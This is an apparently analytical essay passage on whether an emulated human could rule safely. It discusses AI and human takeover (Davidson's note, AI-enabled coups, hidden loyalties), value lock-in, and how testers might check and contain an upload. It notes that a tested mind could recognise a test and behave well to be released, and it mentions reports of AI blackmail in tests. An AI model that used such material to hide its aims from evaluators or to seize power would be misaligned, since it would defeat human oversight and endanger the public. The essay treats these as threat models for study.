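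AI theorists use this argument to explain why an AI whose goals are slightly wrong could be disastrous. Carlsmith argues that nothing in it is specific to AI. Anyone who accepts it completely should fear everyone else's values, and even the values they themselves might hold next year. He doesn't accept it completely, and expects that a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips. He concludes that the danger comes largely from letting any one agent become a dictator, so the problem is as much about the balance of power as about values.

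A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that the world has gained billions of people with different values, yet few feel threatened by those values because none of these people can dictate how everyone else lives. Value differences as large as those found in surveys are mostly harmless between people of roughly equal power. Carlsmith warns against relying on a balance of power alone, since a world divided among many powerful agents who care nothing for humans could be as deadly as one dictator.

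### Rule by a human or by an AI

Some people would accept all of this and still prefer a human ruler, because the alternative might be an AI that seized power with values its makers never intended. Tom Davidson (2025) questions that preference in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He leans only slightly towards its conclusion.

Davidson expects an average AI to live up to human moral standards better than an average human does. He argues that evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty whenever they were advantageous, and that people still often benefit from them. Developers, by contrast, reward an AI mainly for being helpful, honest and kind, and can monitor its behaviour, and even its reasoning, far more closely than any society monitors a child.

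The average is not what matters, however, because an average human or AI would not seize power. Davidson draws a graph to show how this could reverse the comparison, and invented numbers make the effect easy to follow. Score the goodness of an agent's values so that humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, which is better, but their standard deviation is 3, because nobody knows what they will turn out to care about. Only agents that score below −2 seize power. If the scores follow bell curves, the average score of those who seize power is

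μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (−2 − μ)/σ

Here μ is the group's average, σ its standard deviation, φ(z) the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) the share of the curve below z. The result is about −2.4 for humans and −3.6 for AI, so the AI systems that take over are worse than the humans who do, even though AI systems as a whole have a better average than humans.

Davidson then argues that the graph overstates the case. Whether an agent seizes power probably depends less on its ultimate aims than on whether it respects rules and other people's control. Developers might fail to teach an AI to accept correction but succeed in teaching it to care about people. If the same fractions of humans and AI systems seize power as before, but willingness to do so has a correlation of only 0.3 with bad values, the averages become about −0.7 for humans and −0.4 for AI, so AI is again less bad.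 Nobody knows the real correlation, so the model can't be used to determine which kind of takeover would be worse, but it shows what the answer depends on.

Davidson also expects the humans who seize power to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They might torture people out of sadism or revenge, which he thinks an AI would be much less likely to do. But someone who already rules the world has less to gain from mistreating others and might behave better once secure. And he warns that developers increasingly train AI on long automated tasks that reward getting things done. An AI shaped mostly by such training might use the future for something no human would value.

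LessWrong readers' strongest objection to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was that an AI is far more likely than a human to kill everyone. One commenter argued that almost nobody wants humanity extinct, and that most of what people want beyond food and safety involves other people, whether it is love or having everyone cower before them. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed millions of helpers, but a dictator who could replace his subjects with more agreeable AI companions might not keep many of his subjects alive. The first commenter answered that humanity could not recover from extinction but might one day recover from a terrible regime if even a few people survived.

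Other readers doubted the evidence that AI systems are nice. They said a chatbot might behave well because its training and instructions give it a kind character to play, and that the character might not last in a situation as unlike its training as taking over the world. Someone replied that an AI that plays a role in every situation has, for practical purposes, become that character. But nobody can observe how an AI behaves in every situation. Anthropic's blackmail tests, later in 2025, make Davidson's first step less certain than it looked when he wrote it.

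People disagree largely because they have different views of how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, an AI that took over would probably have decent values with one serious flaw, and might well be better than a ruthless human. If it is hard, the AI's apparent kindness is little evidence of its aims, whereas a human dictator would at least want people to exist.

One argument for preferring a human tyrant to a hostile AI does not apply to uploads. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Stalin had to sleep, wanted approval, had a single body that others could harm, and was going to die. An upload might still want approval, but it need not sleep or age, and it can keep backups. A sadistic upload would be as durable as an AI, so it could be worse than either a mortal dictator or an AI with no interest in cruelty.

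The emulated judge is a different case, because other people chose her. Davidson is suspicious of people who seize power, and the judge never sought it. I would rather be ruled by her than by an AI that had seized power, because the AI, unlike her, would already have shown that it disregarded human control. I think Davidson's conclusion is quite plausible for a billionaire who had himself uploaded in order to rule.

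### Whether she would hand power back

If the judge took absolute power in an emergency, she might not give it up afterwards, even if her supporters expected that a decent person would. Dearnaley writes that dictators "basically never retire", because they have made too many enemies to be safe out of office. He offers no data, and there are exceptions. Sulla resigned as dictator of Rome. Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency of Chile in 1990 after losing a referendum, but he remained head of the army and later became a senator for life, with legal immunity. British police still arrested him in London in 1998, which probably gave other dictators a reason to stay in power.

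Dearnaley wonders whether a protection scheme for retiring dictators would make the world better. An upload would need more protection than Pinochet did, because whoever controls her computers can delete her, edit her, or copy her and punish the copies. She would have to trust her successors to keep her running. The judge might accept that risk, since she consented only to a scan after her death and may not mind much whether she continues.

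Her decency could be a reason to stay in power. Suppose that after ten years the emergency is over, and the likely winner of an election promises to abolish legal aid. The judge is sure that innocent people will go to prison as a result. A selfish ruler could be bought off with a palace, but she can't be, because she wants the courts to be fair. She postpones the election for a year, then for another, and each delay seems to her like an act of conscience. The experiments on power suggest she may also become more certain of her own judgement over time.

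Even people who plan to share power tend to think first of people like themselves. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* asked why the first uploads would let everyone else follow once they had gained power. The author replied that, if he were among the first, he would not make himself sole ruler and would probably try to upload a lot of rationalists next, meaning people from the community around LessWrong. The answer was honest and well-meant, but most of humanity would still have to wait for the early uploads to include them.

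A promise to hand power back would be more credible if other people had fixed the date before she took office, so that she did not have to judge whether the emergency was over. In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note, one reader similarly proposes that an AI act as humanity's guardian for a set term and then face re-election or removal. Somebody would also have to be ready to take over. If the judge had made every important decision for thirty years, the country might have no experienced ministers or independent courts left, and she could truthfully say that nobody else was ready.

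None of this would bind her if she changed her mind on the last day. A handover is reliable only if other people can carry it out without her agreement, either because they control the computers she runs on or because the officials and machines that enforce her orders would stop obeying her. But a judge whom others could remove in this way could not have imposed much on them.

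## How an emulated person could gain power

An emulated judge could impose her values on a country only if nobody there could switch her off, overrule her or ignore her. Living rulers reach that position by persuading or frightening other people into obeying them. The judge could do the same, and might also think faster than her opponents, work in many places at once and outlive them. Each of these advantages requires computers, so her power would depend heavily on what it costs to run her.

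### Speed

At 1,000 times human speed, an upload would live a subjective century in 36.5 days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted on LessWrong in 2026, estimates a maximum of about 5 times human speed. At that speed, a subjective century would take 20 years.

The memo assumes that the program recalculates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and that all the chips finish one step before any starts the next. At N times human speed, each step must therefore take at most 100/N microseconds of clock time.

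| Speed | Clock time for a subjective century | Time allowed for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 years | 100 microseconds |
| 5× | 20 years | 20 microseconds |
| 10× | 10 years | 10 microseconds |
| 100× | 1 year | 1 microsecond |
| 1,000× | 36.5 days | 0.1 microseconds |

In the memo's calculation, the emulated brain runs on 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, each handling about 4.3 million neurons. Updating those neurons takes about 11 microseconds. At 5 times human speed, each step of the emulation must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for the chips to exchange signals. At 10 times, the step is too short for the chips to finish updating the neurons. At 100 times, it lasts about as long as one message takes to cross the network and return. At 1,000 times, light travels only 30 metres in a step, which is not far enough to cross a hall that holds 20,000 chips.

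A thousandfold speed would require different assumptions. A much simpler model of each neuron would need less arithmetic, and longer time steps would leave more time to do it. An owner could also buy ten times as many chips, which would cut the arithmetic to about a microsecond per step and leave the network as the main limit. Or engineers could train a small neural network to reproduce what the emulation does. The memo cites Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match the brain's abilities, several hundred times fewer than the memo's own figure for emulating a brain. But a network trained this way would lack much of the mechanism copied from the brain, so there would be much less reason to expect it to have the original person's values.

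The memo's figures are rough, and its author says the AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendices, which contain the detailed computing estimates. The limit on speed is still more persuasive than the exact chip count, because it follows from how often the chips must communicate.

Speed also helps only with the part of a plan that consists of thinking. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses a formula called Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be split between processors. The same formula works for a plan that has to wait for the outside world. If f is the share of the plan that is thinking, and the upload thinks n times as fast as a human, she finishes the whole plan faster by a factor of

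1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If thinking takes 90% of a plan's time at human speed, an upload running at 5 times human speed finishes the plan 3.6 times as fast, and one running at 1,000 times finishes it 9.9 times as fast. If thinking takes only half the time, the factors are 1.7 and 2.0. An upload who needs to build factories or win an election would therefore gain little from extreme speed. She would gain much more in a crisis that lasts a few hours, or in a contest fought entirely through computers.

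### Copying

A human worker needs two or three decades of growth and education to become productive, but a trained upload can be duplicated as fast as a computer can copy the file. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that software is easy to reproduce exactly as long as there is hardware to run it.

For uploads, the hardware is the difficulty. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of them would be a million chips, enough for 50 uploads at 20,000 chips each. At $2 per chip per hour, each upload costs $40,000 an hour, and the yearly bill is

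50 × $40,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ $17.5 billion

At 5 times human speed, the 50 copies would together live up to 250 subjective years in each calendar year, at about $70 million per subjective year. The memo estimates that each copy would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, so the same money might run 25 to 100 copies. A large government could afford enough copies of the judge to fill a cabinet and the senior courts, but not nearly enough to staff a civil service or an army.

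These are 2027 prices, however, and nobody expects a human emulation by then. Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years for twenty years, it would fall by a factor of 2⁸, or 256. An upload would then cost about $156 an hour, less than the memo's assumed $200 for a senior professional, and $17.5 billion would pay for 12,800 copies. The number of copies therefore depends much more on when emulation arrives than on the details of today's chips. The copies' speed would not improve in the same way, because cheaper chips don't make signals travel faster.

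### Copies that share aims

Twelve thousand copies of a person would be far more powerful if they acted together. Shulman calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice herself for the group's aims. A government could make one from the judge by saving her state once tests show she is loyal. It would run copies of that state briefly, delete them before experience changed their views, and replace them with fresh copies. Shulman thinks a regime could staff its army, police and bureaucracy this way, perhaps with one copy to watch each resident.

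That last idea requires very cheap emulation. By the memo's 2027 figures, watching ten million residents would take 200 billion chips, 2,000 times the world's supply. Even after the 256-fold fall in price, it would cost almost $14 trillion a year. A smaller force would still be useful to a ruler, because living dictators constantly worry whether their guards and generals will stay loyal.

Shulman argues that copies might accept deletion, since a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do it any number of times if other copies could carry on her life. He also cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Someone who believes that may regard deletion as no worse than losing the memory of one evening.

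Its members' willingness to sacrifice themselves could also make such a group dangerous to its neighbours. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would deter ordinary people, because each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism might accept the loss, since it could build new hardware from the spoils of war and restore its members from storage.

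Copying someone doesn't by itself produce this kind of unity. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply to Shulman, points out that copies who all put the individual first would have no special advantage as a group. Ten copies of a selfish man would each want the same house for himself, while ten copies of the judge would all want fair courts and wouldn't care much which copy achieved them. Copies of a principled person may therefore be better suited to forming a superorganism than copies of a selfish one.

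Hanson doubts that shared values would lead to a single ruler. He argues that in nature and in human organisations, small groups such as a team or a firm share values much more closely than a nation or the world does. Parts of a large system adapt to different work, and detecting and correcting the resulting differences takes a lot of effort. Copies restarted from one saved state would avoid that problem but would learn less. A copy who had spent years on tax law could not easily merge its knowledge with that of a copy who had spent years on shipbuilding, so a group limited to one all-purpose version would be worse at both jobs than a group of specialists.

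Hanson also thinks uploads could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property, contracts and trade, as people do now. An upload could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy. He concludes that many uploads would compete, and that groups of them might be somewhat larger than today's organisations, but he sees no reason to expect one that spans the world.

Hanson's argument is persuasive for a market, where a group that stopped learning would lose customers to one that kept learning. It is weaker for a palace guard, which a ruler values more for loyalty than for inventiveness. A state can pay an inefficient guard out of taxes for a long time. Hanson's competing uploads would also need someone to enforce their property rights, and whoever did that would be in a good position to take over.

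Shulman doesn't treat a single ruling group as necessarily bad. He notes that reliable copies could also enforce a liberal constitution, or police a treaty between states that distrust each other. To police a treaty, each side would contribute copies to a joint inspection team. The team could send only short, public messages and would regularly return to a saved state, so that no inspector could take military secrets home. The same method could protect people from a tyrant or make one almost impossible to remove, depending on whose copies are used and who can stop them.

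### Stolen hardware

An upload without a government's budget might try to steal computing power. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that much of the danger depends on whether computer owners can prevent this. Emulation looks comparatively safe if they can, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

Sotala's example of theft shows how much an emulated person's ability to gain power by stealing computers depends on the computation an emulation needs. He imagines a digital mind that takes over about 350,000 personal computers, as many as the largest criminal networks of the time controlled, after each has become a hundred times more powerful. If the mind needs 10¹³ operations a second, the network can run 12,000 copies of it. The memo's central estimate for an upload is 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about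 five times the capacity of the entire network. Home computers also take milliseconds to exchange messages, while the parts of an emulated brain would need to exchange them thousands of times a second, so even a larger network would run an upload very slowly.

A fugitive upload would probably need most of a large data centre to run at human speed, and the owners would likely notice. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slow processors would make its effects more gradual. If the first successful scan came after decades of falling prices, thousands of copies might be running within days, before governments had any experience with uploads.

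### Enhancement

An upload might also become more intelligent, which would give her an advantage that copying and speed cannot. To show how much software can improve without better hardware, Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that could be solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But programmers wrote and understood those algorithms, and Sotala expects an upload to have a harder time improving herself than an AI designed to be easy to modify.

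If nobody understood the brain well enough to redesign it, engineers would have to rely on an evolutionary search among altered copies. Shulman adds that they could vary the copies' training without altering their brains. A thousand copies would cost about $29 billion a month at the memo's prices, so a search on this scale is another advantage that would be practical only once emulation had been around for a while or computing was much cheaper.

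A simpler method would work from the start. Shulman points out that an owner could save an upload when she is most alert and begin each short task from that state, so that she always works at her best. He thinks this could multiply her output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. The gain would occur only once, however, and would not lead to ever greater intelligence.

### Cheaper minds than an upload

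An upload could have all these advantages and still be weak, because de novo AI would probably be cheaper and more capable. The memo estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An AI can write a 2,000-word report for a few cents, while an upload would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, making the report more than a million times as expensive. Cheaper chips would not close the gap, since they would make AI cheaper too. If AI continued to improve during the decades before emulation, an upload relying on her own intelligence to seize power would face governments and companies advised by much more intelligent AI.

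This objection rules out most scenarios in which an upload takes over the world by thinking quickly. It leaves two ways an upload could gain power. Governments might hold back other AI, or the upload might command it.

The first would require a worldwide halt to advanced AI that lasted until emulation was ready. The memo's author gives about a 10% chance that international politics would allow such a halt, and a 10% chance that emulation would be useful for safety at all. Both figures are guesses. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that unfinished emulation research would probably help AI developers long before it produced an upload.

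A halt would also make uploads easier to monitor, because governments would have to watch large computers to enforce it, and an upload needs a very large one. But the enforcers might run uploads themselves. 80,000 Hours warns that the world could face two dangerous transitions, first to emulation and later to a more capable kind of AI. An upload who came to power during the halt could decide when to end it and whose values the later AI served. She could do this even if that AI was cleverer than she was, as long as she controlled the people who built it.

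### Commanding AI systems

An upload who commands AI systems doesn't have to compete with them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use such systems to take over a country, including an established democracy. Dictators today need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. AI systems better than human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking could do much of this work, and they might not refuse.

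The report describes three conditions that would make a coup easier. An institution's leaders might have an AI workforce loyal only to them. Developers might build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities. In Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson also distinguishes three kinds of takeover. Plotters could use the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own forces, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on them.

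The emulated judge would meet the first condition on the day she took office, because the government installed her to direct its AI systems. Without using force, she could gradually replace officials who might refuse her orders with obedient software, perhaps with good intentions each time, until nobody was left who could reverse her decisions.

A living president could also do all of this, and probably sooner, because AI capable of supporting a coup is likely to exist before emulation does. Emulation would change four things.

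Fifty copies of an uploaded ruler, each running at 5 times human speed, would give her up to 250 times as much attention as a living ruler has, so she could check decisions that a living ruler would have to leave to subordinates.

The upload could also fill the most sensitive posts with copies of herself. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power through AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it, so the AI could take power for itself. With copies, she would have overseers whose aims she knows. They might not be enough, because each copy might oversee thousands of AI systems that think better than she does.

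She would be harder to kill than a living ruler, since she could keep backups in several countries, but she would depend on machines to keep running. The chips for a single copy would use about 14 megawatts of electricity, and technicians who refused to obey her could cut off the supply. Until robots ran her data centres, the technicians would have the kind of power over her that palace guards have over a king.

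Finally, an emulated person would not grow old. For this reason, an emulated ruler may be more likely to have taken power before being uploaded than after. A dictator could use AI to take over, wait until emulation worked, and have himself uploaded to stay in power.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that developers check their systems for secret loyalties. Both measures would also make it harder for an uploaded person to gain power. If one company's AI ran the police and another's ran the courts, and neither had orders to obey her unconditionally, she would again have to persuade other people to support her.

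### Value lock-in

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs for a very long time and nobody else can change it. No ruler has so far held power past death. Mao Zedong died in 1976, and a little over two years later Deng Xiaoping began to reverse much of Mao's economic policy. No one had been able to do that while Mao was alive. If the ruler were an upload who did not age, successors would not get this opportunity.

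A dictator's death has been a less reliable remedy than Mao's example suggests. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Successors may change policies, as Deng did, but they usually keep the system that put them in charge. Many dictators also lose power before they die. Milan Svolik found that, of 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed about two thirds in coups.

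An undying ruler would still face these other dangers, and over a long reign they would add up. If she has a chance h of losing power each year, the probability that she is still ruling after t years is

(1 − h)ᵗ

An immortal ruler with a 3% yearly risk of losing power has about a 5% chance of ruling for a century. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, she has about a 90% chance of ruling for a century and a 37% chance of ruling for a thousand years. Immortality alone therefore does not produce lock-in. The danger is greater if AI systems or copies also replace the insiders who would otherwise overthrow her.

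In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make some values last for millions of years or longer. Computers can store information in many places and repair any damaged copy, and AI systems could keep enforcing the values that information specified. An emulation would be one way to store a person's values without writing them down. A regime could keep the original scan of a person chosen as judge, let AI systems govern, and start a fresh copy of her whenever they needed a ruling. Because each ruling would come from a new copy, her values would have no time to drift.

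Even this arrangement could fail. A foreign state might defeat the regime, so the regime would probably need to dominate all its rivals or reach a lasting settlement with them. The AI systems might misrepresent cases to the judge. She would have only a few hours to understand a world centuries after her own, and whoever chose what to tell her could largely decide how she ruled. If the regime instead let her run continuously so that she could learn, her values might change, or copies of her with different experiences might disagree and split the government between them.

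She might also decide to give up power. If she ran continuously as a judge, she could be persuaded over many years that later generations should govern themselves. If a regime instead restarted her from the same scan each time it consulted her, it would get only her first-day response to that argument, which would be much the same every time.

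## Testing and limiting an emulation

A government planning to install the emulated judge could test her first and limit her afterwards. Her engineers could do both more thoroughly than with a living candidate, because they could save her program, restart it from the same moment, slow it down and stop it. But each of these methods would miss some faults, and several would seriously wrong her if she is a person.

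### Animals first

A cautious team would emulate animals before any human, and check each emulation against living animals of the same species. The check is much stricter if the researchers interfere with both. They might give living mice a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors, strengthen the emulated mouse's dopamine signals to match, and see whether its behaviour changes as theirs does. They might also scramble the emulated mouse's wiring. If it behaves just as well afterwards, the copied wiring can't be producing the behaviour. The team can then correct any errors it finds in the emulation's chemistry or update rules before it emulates a person.

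Animal tests are much less useful for finding the faults that matter most in a ruler, because animals have no views on questions such as whether courts should sit in public. Koenigs and colleagues studied patients with prefrontal damage who differed from other people mainly in how they judged certain moral dilemmas, and researchers can put such dilemmas only to humans.

Emulated animals might also suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat them. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports his advice that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental processes as the animal it copies. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain out of the model. Either measure would make validation harder, because an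 emulated mouse that feels no pain won't learn to avoid a shock as a living mouse does. Gizmodo also reports his point that researchers will probably have to experiment on living animals at first to make the emulations accurate.

### Comparing the upload with the original

Ideally, testers would compare the judge and her upload over a minute, then a day, a month and a year. An emulation that could not change would fail within a day, while one that changed by slightly wrong rules might pass for months. But scanning destroys the brain, so testers can compare the upload only with what the judge leaves behind. Before she died, she could answer several hundred questions twice, a few weeks apart. The upload would then answer the same questions, and its answers should differ from hers no more than her two sets of answers differed from each other. This tests the upload only at the start, before its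 own experiences have changed it.

If engineers ever learn to scan a brain without destroying it, they could keep comparing the judge with the upload for years. Even a perfect copy would come to differ from the judge, because the two would lead different lives. Engineers could estimate how much difference to expect by running two copies of the upload in different surroundings. If the judge differed from each copy much more than the copies differed from each other, something would probably be wrong with the emulation.

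A match over one year is good evidence about the second year but poor evidence about the hundredth. If an error in the update rules always pushed the emulation in the same direction, its effect could be just too small for testers to notice after a year but a hundred times as large after a century.

The first version and many later ones would probably fail the comparison. Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems in developing a working upload, since each one may be a person.

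### Rerunning a saved mind

With a saved copy, testers could put the judge through the same afternoon many times. Shulman proposes testing copies exhaustively in staged situations while engineers observe the software directly. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon also suggests retesting a person from the same starting point and then fitting that person into a carefully designed role. Salamon compares the result to a panopticon, a prison built so that guards can watch every inmate, and says moral objections might prevent it.

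Testers could offer the judge a bribe, bring before her a friend accused of fraud, or tell her that an emergency has given her control of the army. After each test, they would restore the saved copy, which would have no memory of it.

Suppose they run 300 independent trials and the judge does nothing harmful in any of them. If she has a probability p of acting harmfully in each trial, the chance of a clean record is

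(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that her failure rate is no more than about 1%. She may be far better than that, but 300 trials can't show it. If her rate really is 1% and she makes 1,000 decisions in office, the chance of at least one harmful decision is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

More trials would lower the limit, but slowly.

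| Clean independent trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of a failure in 1,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

Even 300,000 trials might be affordable. If each lasted one subjective hour, and the upload ran at five times natural speed for $40,000 per hour of real time, the trials would cost $2.4 billion at 2027 prices. They would cost far less by the time anyone could emulate a human.

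A clean record means less if the engineers adjusted the upload until she passed. A version with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If engineers try twenty such versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass by luck. They could guard against this by reserving some test situations and using them only once, on the final version.

#### Why the reruns are not independent

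The calculation counts each trial as new evidence, but reruns of one mind have almost everything in common. If the program contains no randomness, restoring the same state and repeating the same situation will always produce the same decision, so 300 reruns provide no more evidence than one. Adding random noise to the simulated neurons would vary the details but leave her memories and loyalties the same. If the testers run each of ten situations thirty times, and she always decides a given situation the same way, they have ten pieces of evidence, and the limit on her failure rate is about 26% rather than 1%.

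All the reruns could also mislead the testers for the same reason. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company that tests an emulation called Emma by making her believe she has escaped into the real world. Bradley and Saad point out that a mind like hers could realise it was in a test and behave well to be released. Suppose the judge's testers begin by thinking there is an 80% chance that the judge is safe, a 10% chance that she is dangerous and will show it, and a 10% chance that she is dangerous and will hide it. If she behaves well through a long run of trials, the testers can rule out only the second possibility, and the chance that she is dangerous and hiding it rises from 10% to about 11%.

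Observing the software directly might help if engineers learned to recognise deception in an emulated brain. Bradley and Saad describe another precaution, which is to keep the emulation permanently unsure whether it is still being tested. An emulated judge might then behave well out of caution, but she might also treat a real massacre as a test, or care less about a defendant who might not be real.

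Copies of an emulation also share its faults. Fifty copies of one judge could all make the same strange mistake in one week, which would rarely happen with fifty living judges.

#### Conditions nobody tested

However many times the testers rerun the trials, they learn only how the judge behaves in situations like those they staged. The 1% limit applies only to situations that resemble the trials and arise about as often. The testers would have to think of the dangerous situations themselves, and the judge might govern for two hundred years in a world that none of them could imagine. They also can't give her unstoppable power as an experiment, because she would have it only if they could no longer switch her off, and by then the takeover would have happened. They can only try to convince her that nobody can stop her.

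### Human speed and ordinary company

The government could keep the upload near natural speed by limiting how often her chips update each neuron. At that speed, people could follow what she was doing and object before she had finished. Sandberg (2018) warns in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that faster computing opens a gap between the speed of a system and the speed of its supervisors. If the judge ran five times as fast as a brain and her supervisors went home for sixteen hours each night, she would live 80 subjective hours before they came back.

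A limit on speed alone is easy to get round by running more copies. Fifty copies at natural speed live as many subjective hours in a day as one copy running fifty times as fast. The limit would therefore have to cover the total subjective time of all the upload's copies. Competition would also weaken the limit, because a government that kept its upload slow might fear a rival that ran its own faster.

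The upload might want to stay near human speed too. Sandberg's 2014 paper, quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Random Rights Are Bad*, describes a very fast emulation as cut off by signal delays and by the "glacial slowness" of biological humans. Sandberg concludes that emulated people need real-time contact with the outside world if they are to enjoy human rights. Robin Hanson, who runs the blog, objects to making such contact compulsory. The cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to her speed, so if natural speed were required, an upload content with a thousandth of it would be a thousand times as expensive and might never exist. A commenter replied that uploads could waive the right. That is a good answer when the rule protects the upload, but she could not waive a speed limit that protected everyone else.

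Talking to old friends and colleagues every week would help keep the emulated judge content, and they might notice a new coldness that the questionnaires didn't cover. But they might also grow fond of her and make excuses, or change along with her so gradually that none of them noticed.

### Changes to her mind

A strict ban on self-modification would give the upload no way to change her own program. A less strict rule would let her propose changes, which engineers would make in a copy and test beside an unaltered one before approving them. Salamon warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them, which is a reason to keep each change small.

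Changing an emulation in small steps is also risky, because losses of caution too slight for testers to notice can add up. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the first one as well as the previous one.

Even a complete ban wouldn't stop her mind from changing. A person can make herself more ruthless by spending years with ruthless people, or more devout by praying every day, and an upload that learns could do the same. To prevent this, the company in Bradley and Saad's story gives Emma a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. A judge with that aversion would be easier to predict, but she could hardly notice that she had become unjust.

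Competition would threaten this limit as well. Shulman expects that where a small gain in productivity decides who prospers, rivals would adopt alterations that risked insanity or changed values, and everyone else would have to follow.

### Tasks, resources and copies

Restricting an upload's work and resources would limit the damage she could do if the tests had misread her mind and missed a fault. The government could let an uploaded judge decide appeals but give her no authority over the police, allow her a fixed number of chips, and require a licence for each copy.

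Limits on her tasks would tend to loosen. The judge might decide appeals so well that ministers began asking her about budgets, and later about appointments. Each request might be sensible, and she might never ask for a wider role. Restricting her to advice also limits her power less if nobody dares to ignore it.

A limit on the number of copies depends on computer security. An upload or a thief could copy the program to another machine without leaving a trace on the original, a violation that Sandberg's 2014 paper mentions. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that publishing emulation research and code would make the technology safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour openness, but a country that relied on a limit of ten copies would want much firmer grounds for believing that no others existed.

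### Pausing and restoring

Engineers can pause an upload and restart her a year later, and she need not notice the gap. They can also return her to an earlier state. Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that uploads could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. If an uploaded judge had a breakdown at noon, engineers could restore her from a copy saved at 11:55 and find out what caused it.

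Restoring works best against sudden damage. If her values had drifted over ten years, the engineers would have to choose which year to return to, and she would lose what she had learned since. If the same cases and colleagues had caused the drift, she would probably drift again. Restoring her also wouldn't release anyone she had wrongly imprisoned.

An emulated person becomes harder to pause as she becomes more useful. Once hospitals and courts can't function without her orders, people may die if she is stopped for a week, and officials will put off a pause until they are certain something is wrong. They could avoid this delay by having human deputies regularly practice her work and by pausing her on a fixed date every month, whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

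### What the safeguards would do to a person

If an upload is a person, many of these measures are ones no decent government would use on it. Bradley and Saad make their case with a fictional emulation called Emma. In the story, AI disasters in the 2030s lead governments to halt work on larger AI models, and by 2080 a company is building human emulations instead. Emma starts as a blend of thousands of volunteers' brains. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind works like that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and it takes roughly another million years to become coherent. The company then repeatedly tempts her to harm humanity, erases her memory and adjusts her, until she behaves well enough to sell.

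They identify ten wrongs in this treatment: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting of her abilities and disenfranchisement. They argue that each would be a serious wrong if someone did it to a human, that Emma probably has interests comparable to a human's, and that aligning her could easily involve all ten. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such a mind until someone can meet these objections, but not that aligning it ethically is impossible or that companies should release it unaligned. They also consider several remedies.

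| Wrong | Remedy | Bradley and Saad's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Save backups | Creates more Emmas, and nobody has a plan for keeping them all |
| Suffering | Watch for brain states linked to pain | Her states may be unlike any that scientists know |
| Exploitation | Pay her | She can't seek other work or easily use the money |
| Confinement | Give her freedom inside a virtual world | An innocent prisoner is still a prisoner |
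| Disenfranchisement | Appoint someone to defend her interests | That person has no say over the wider laws she lives under |

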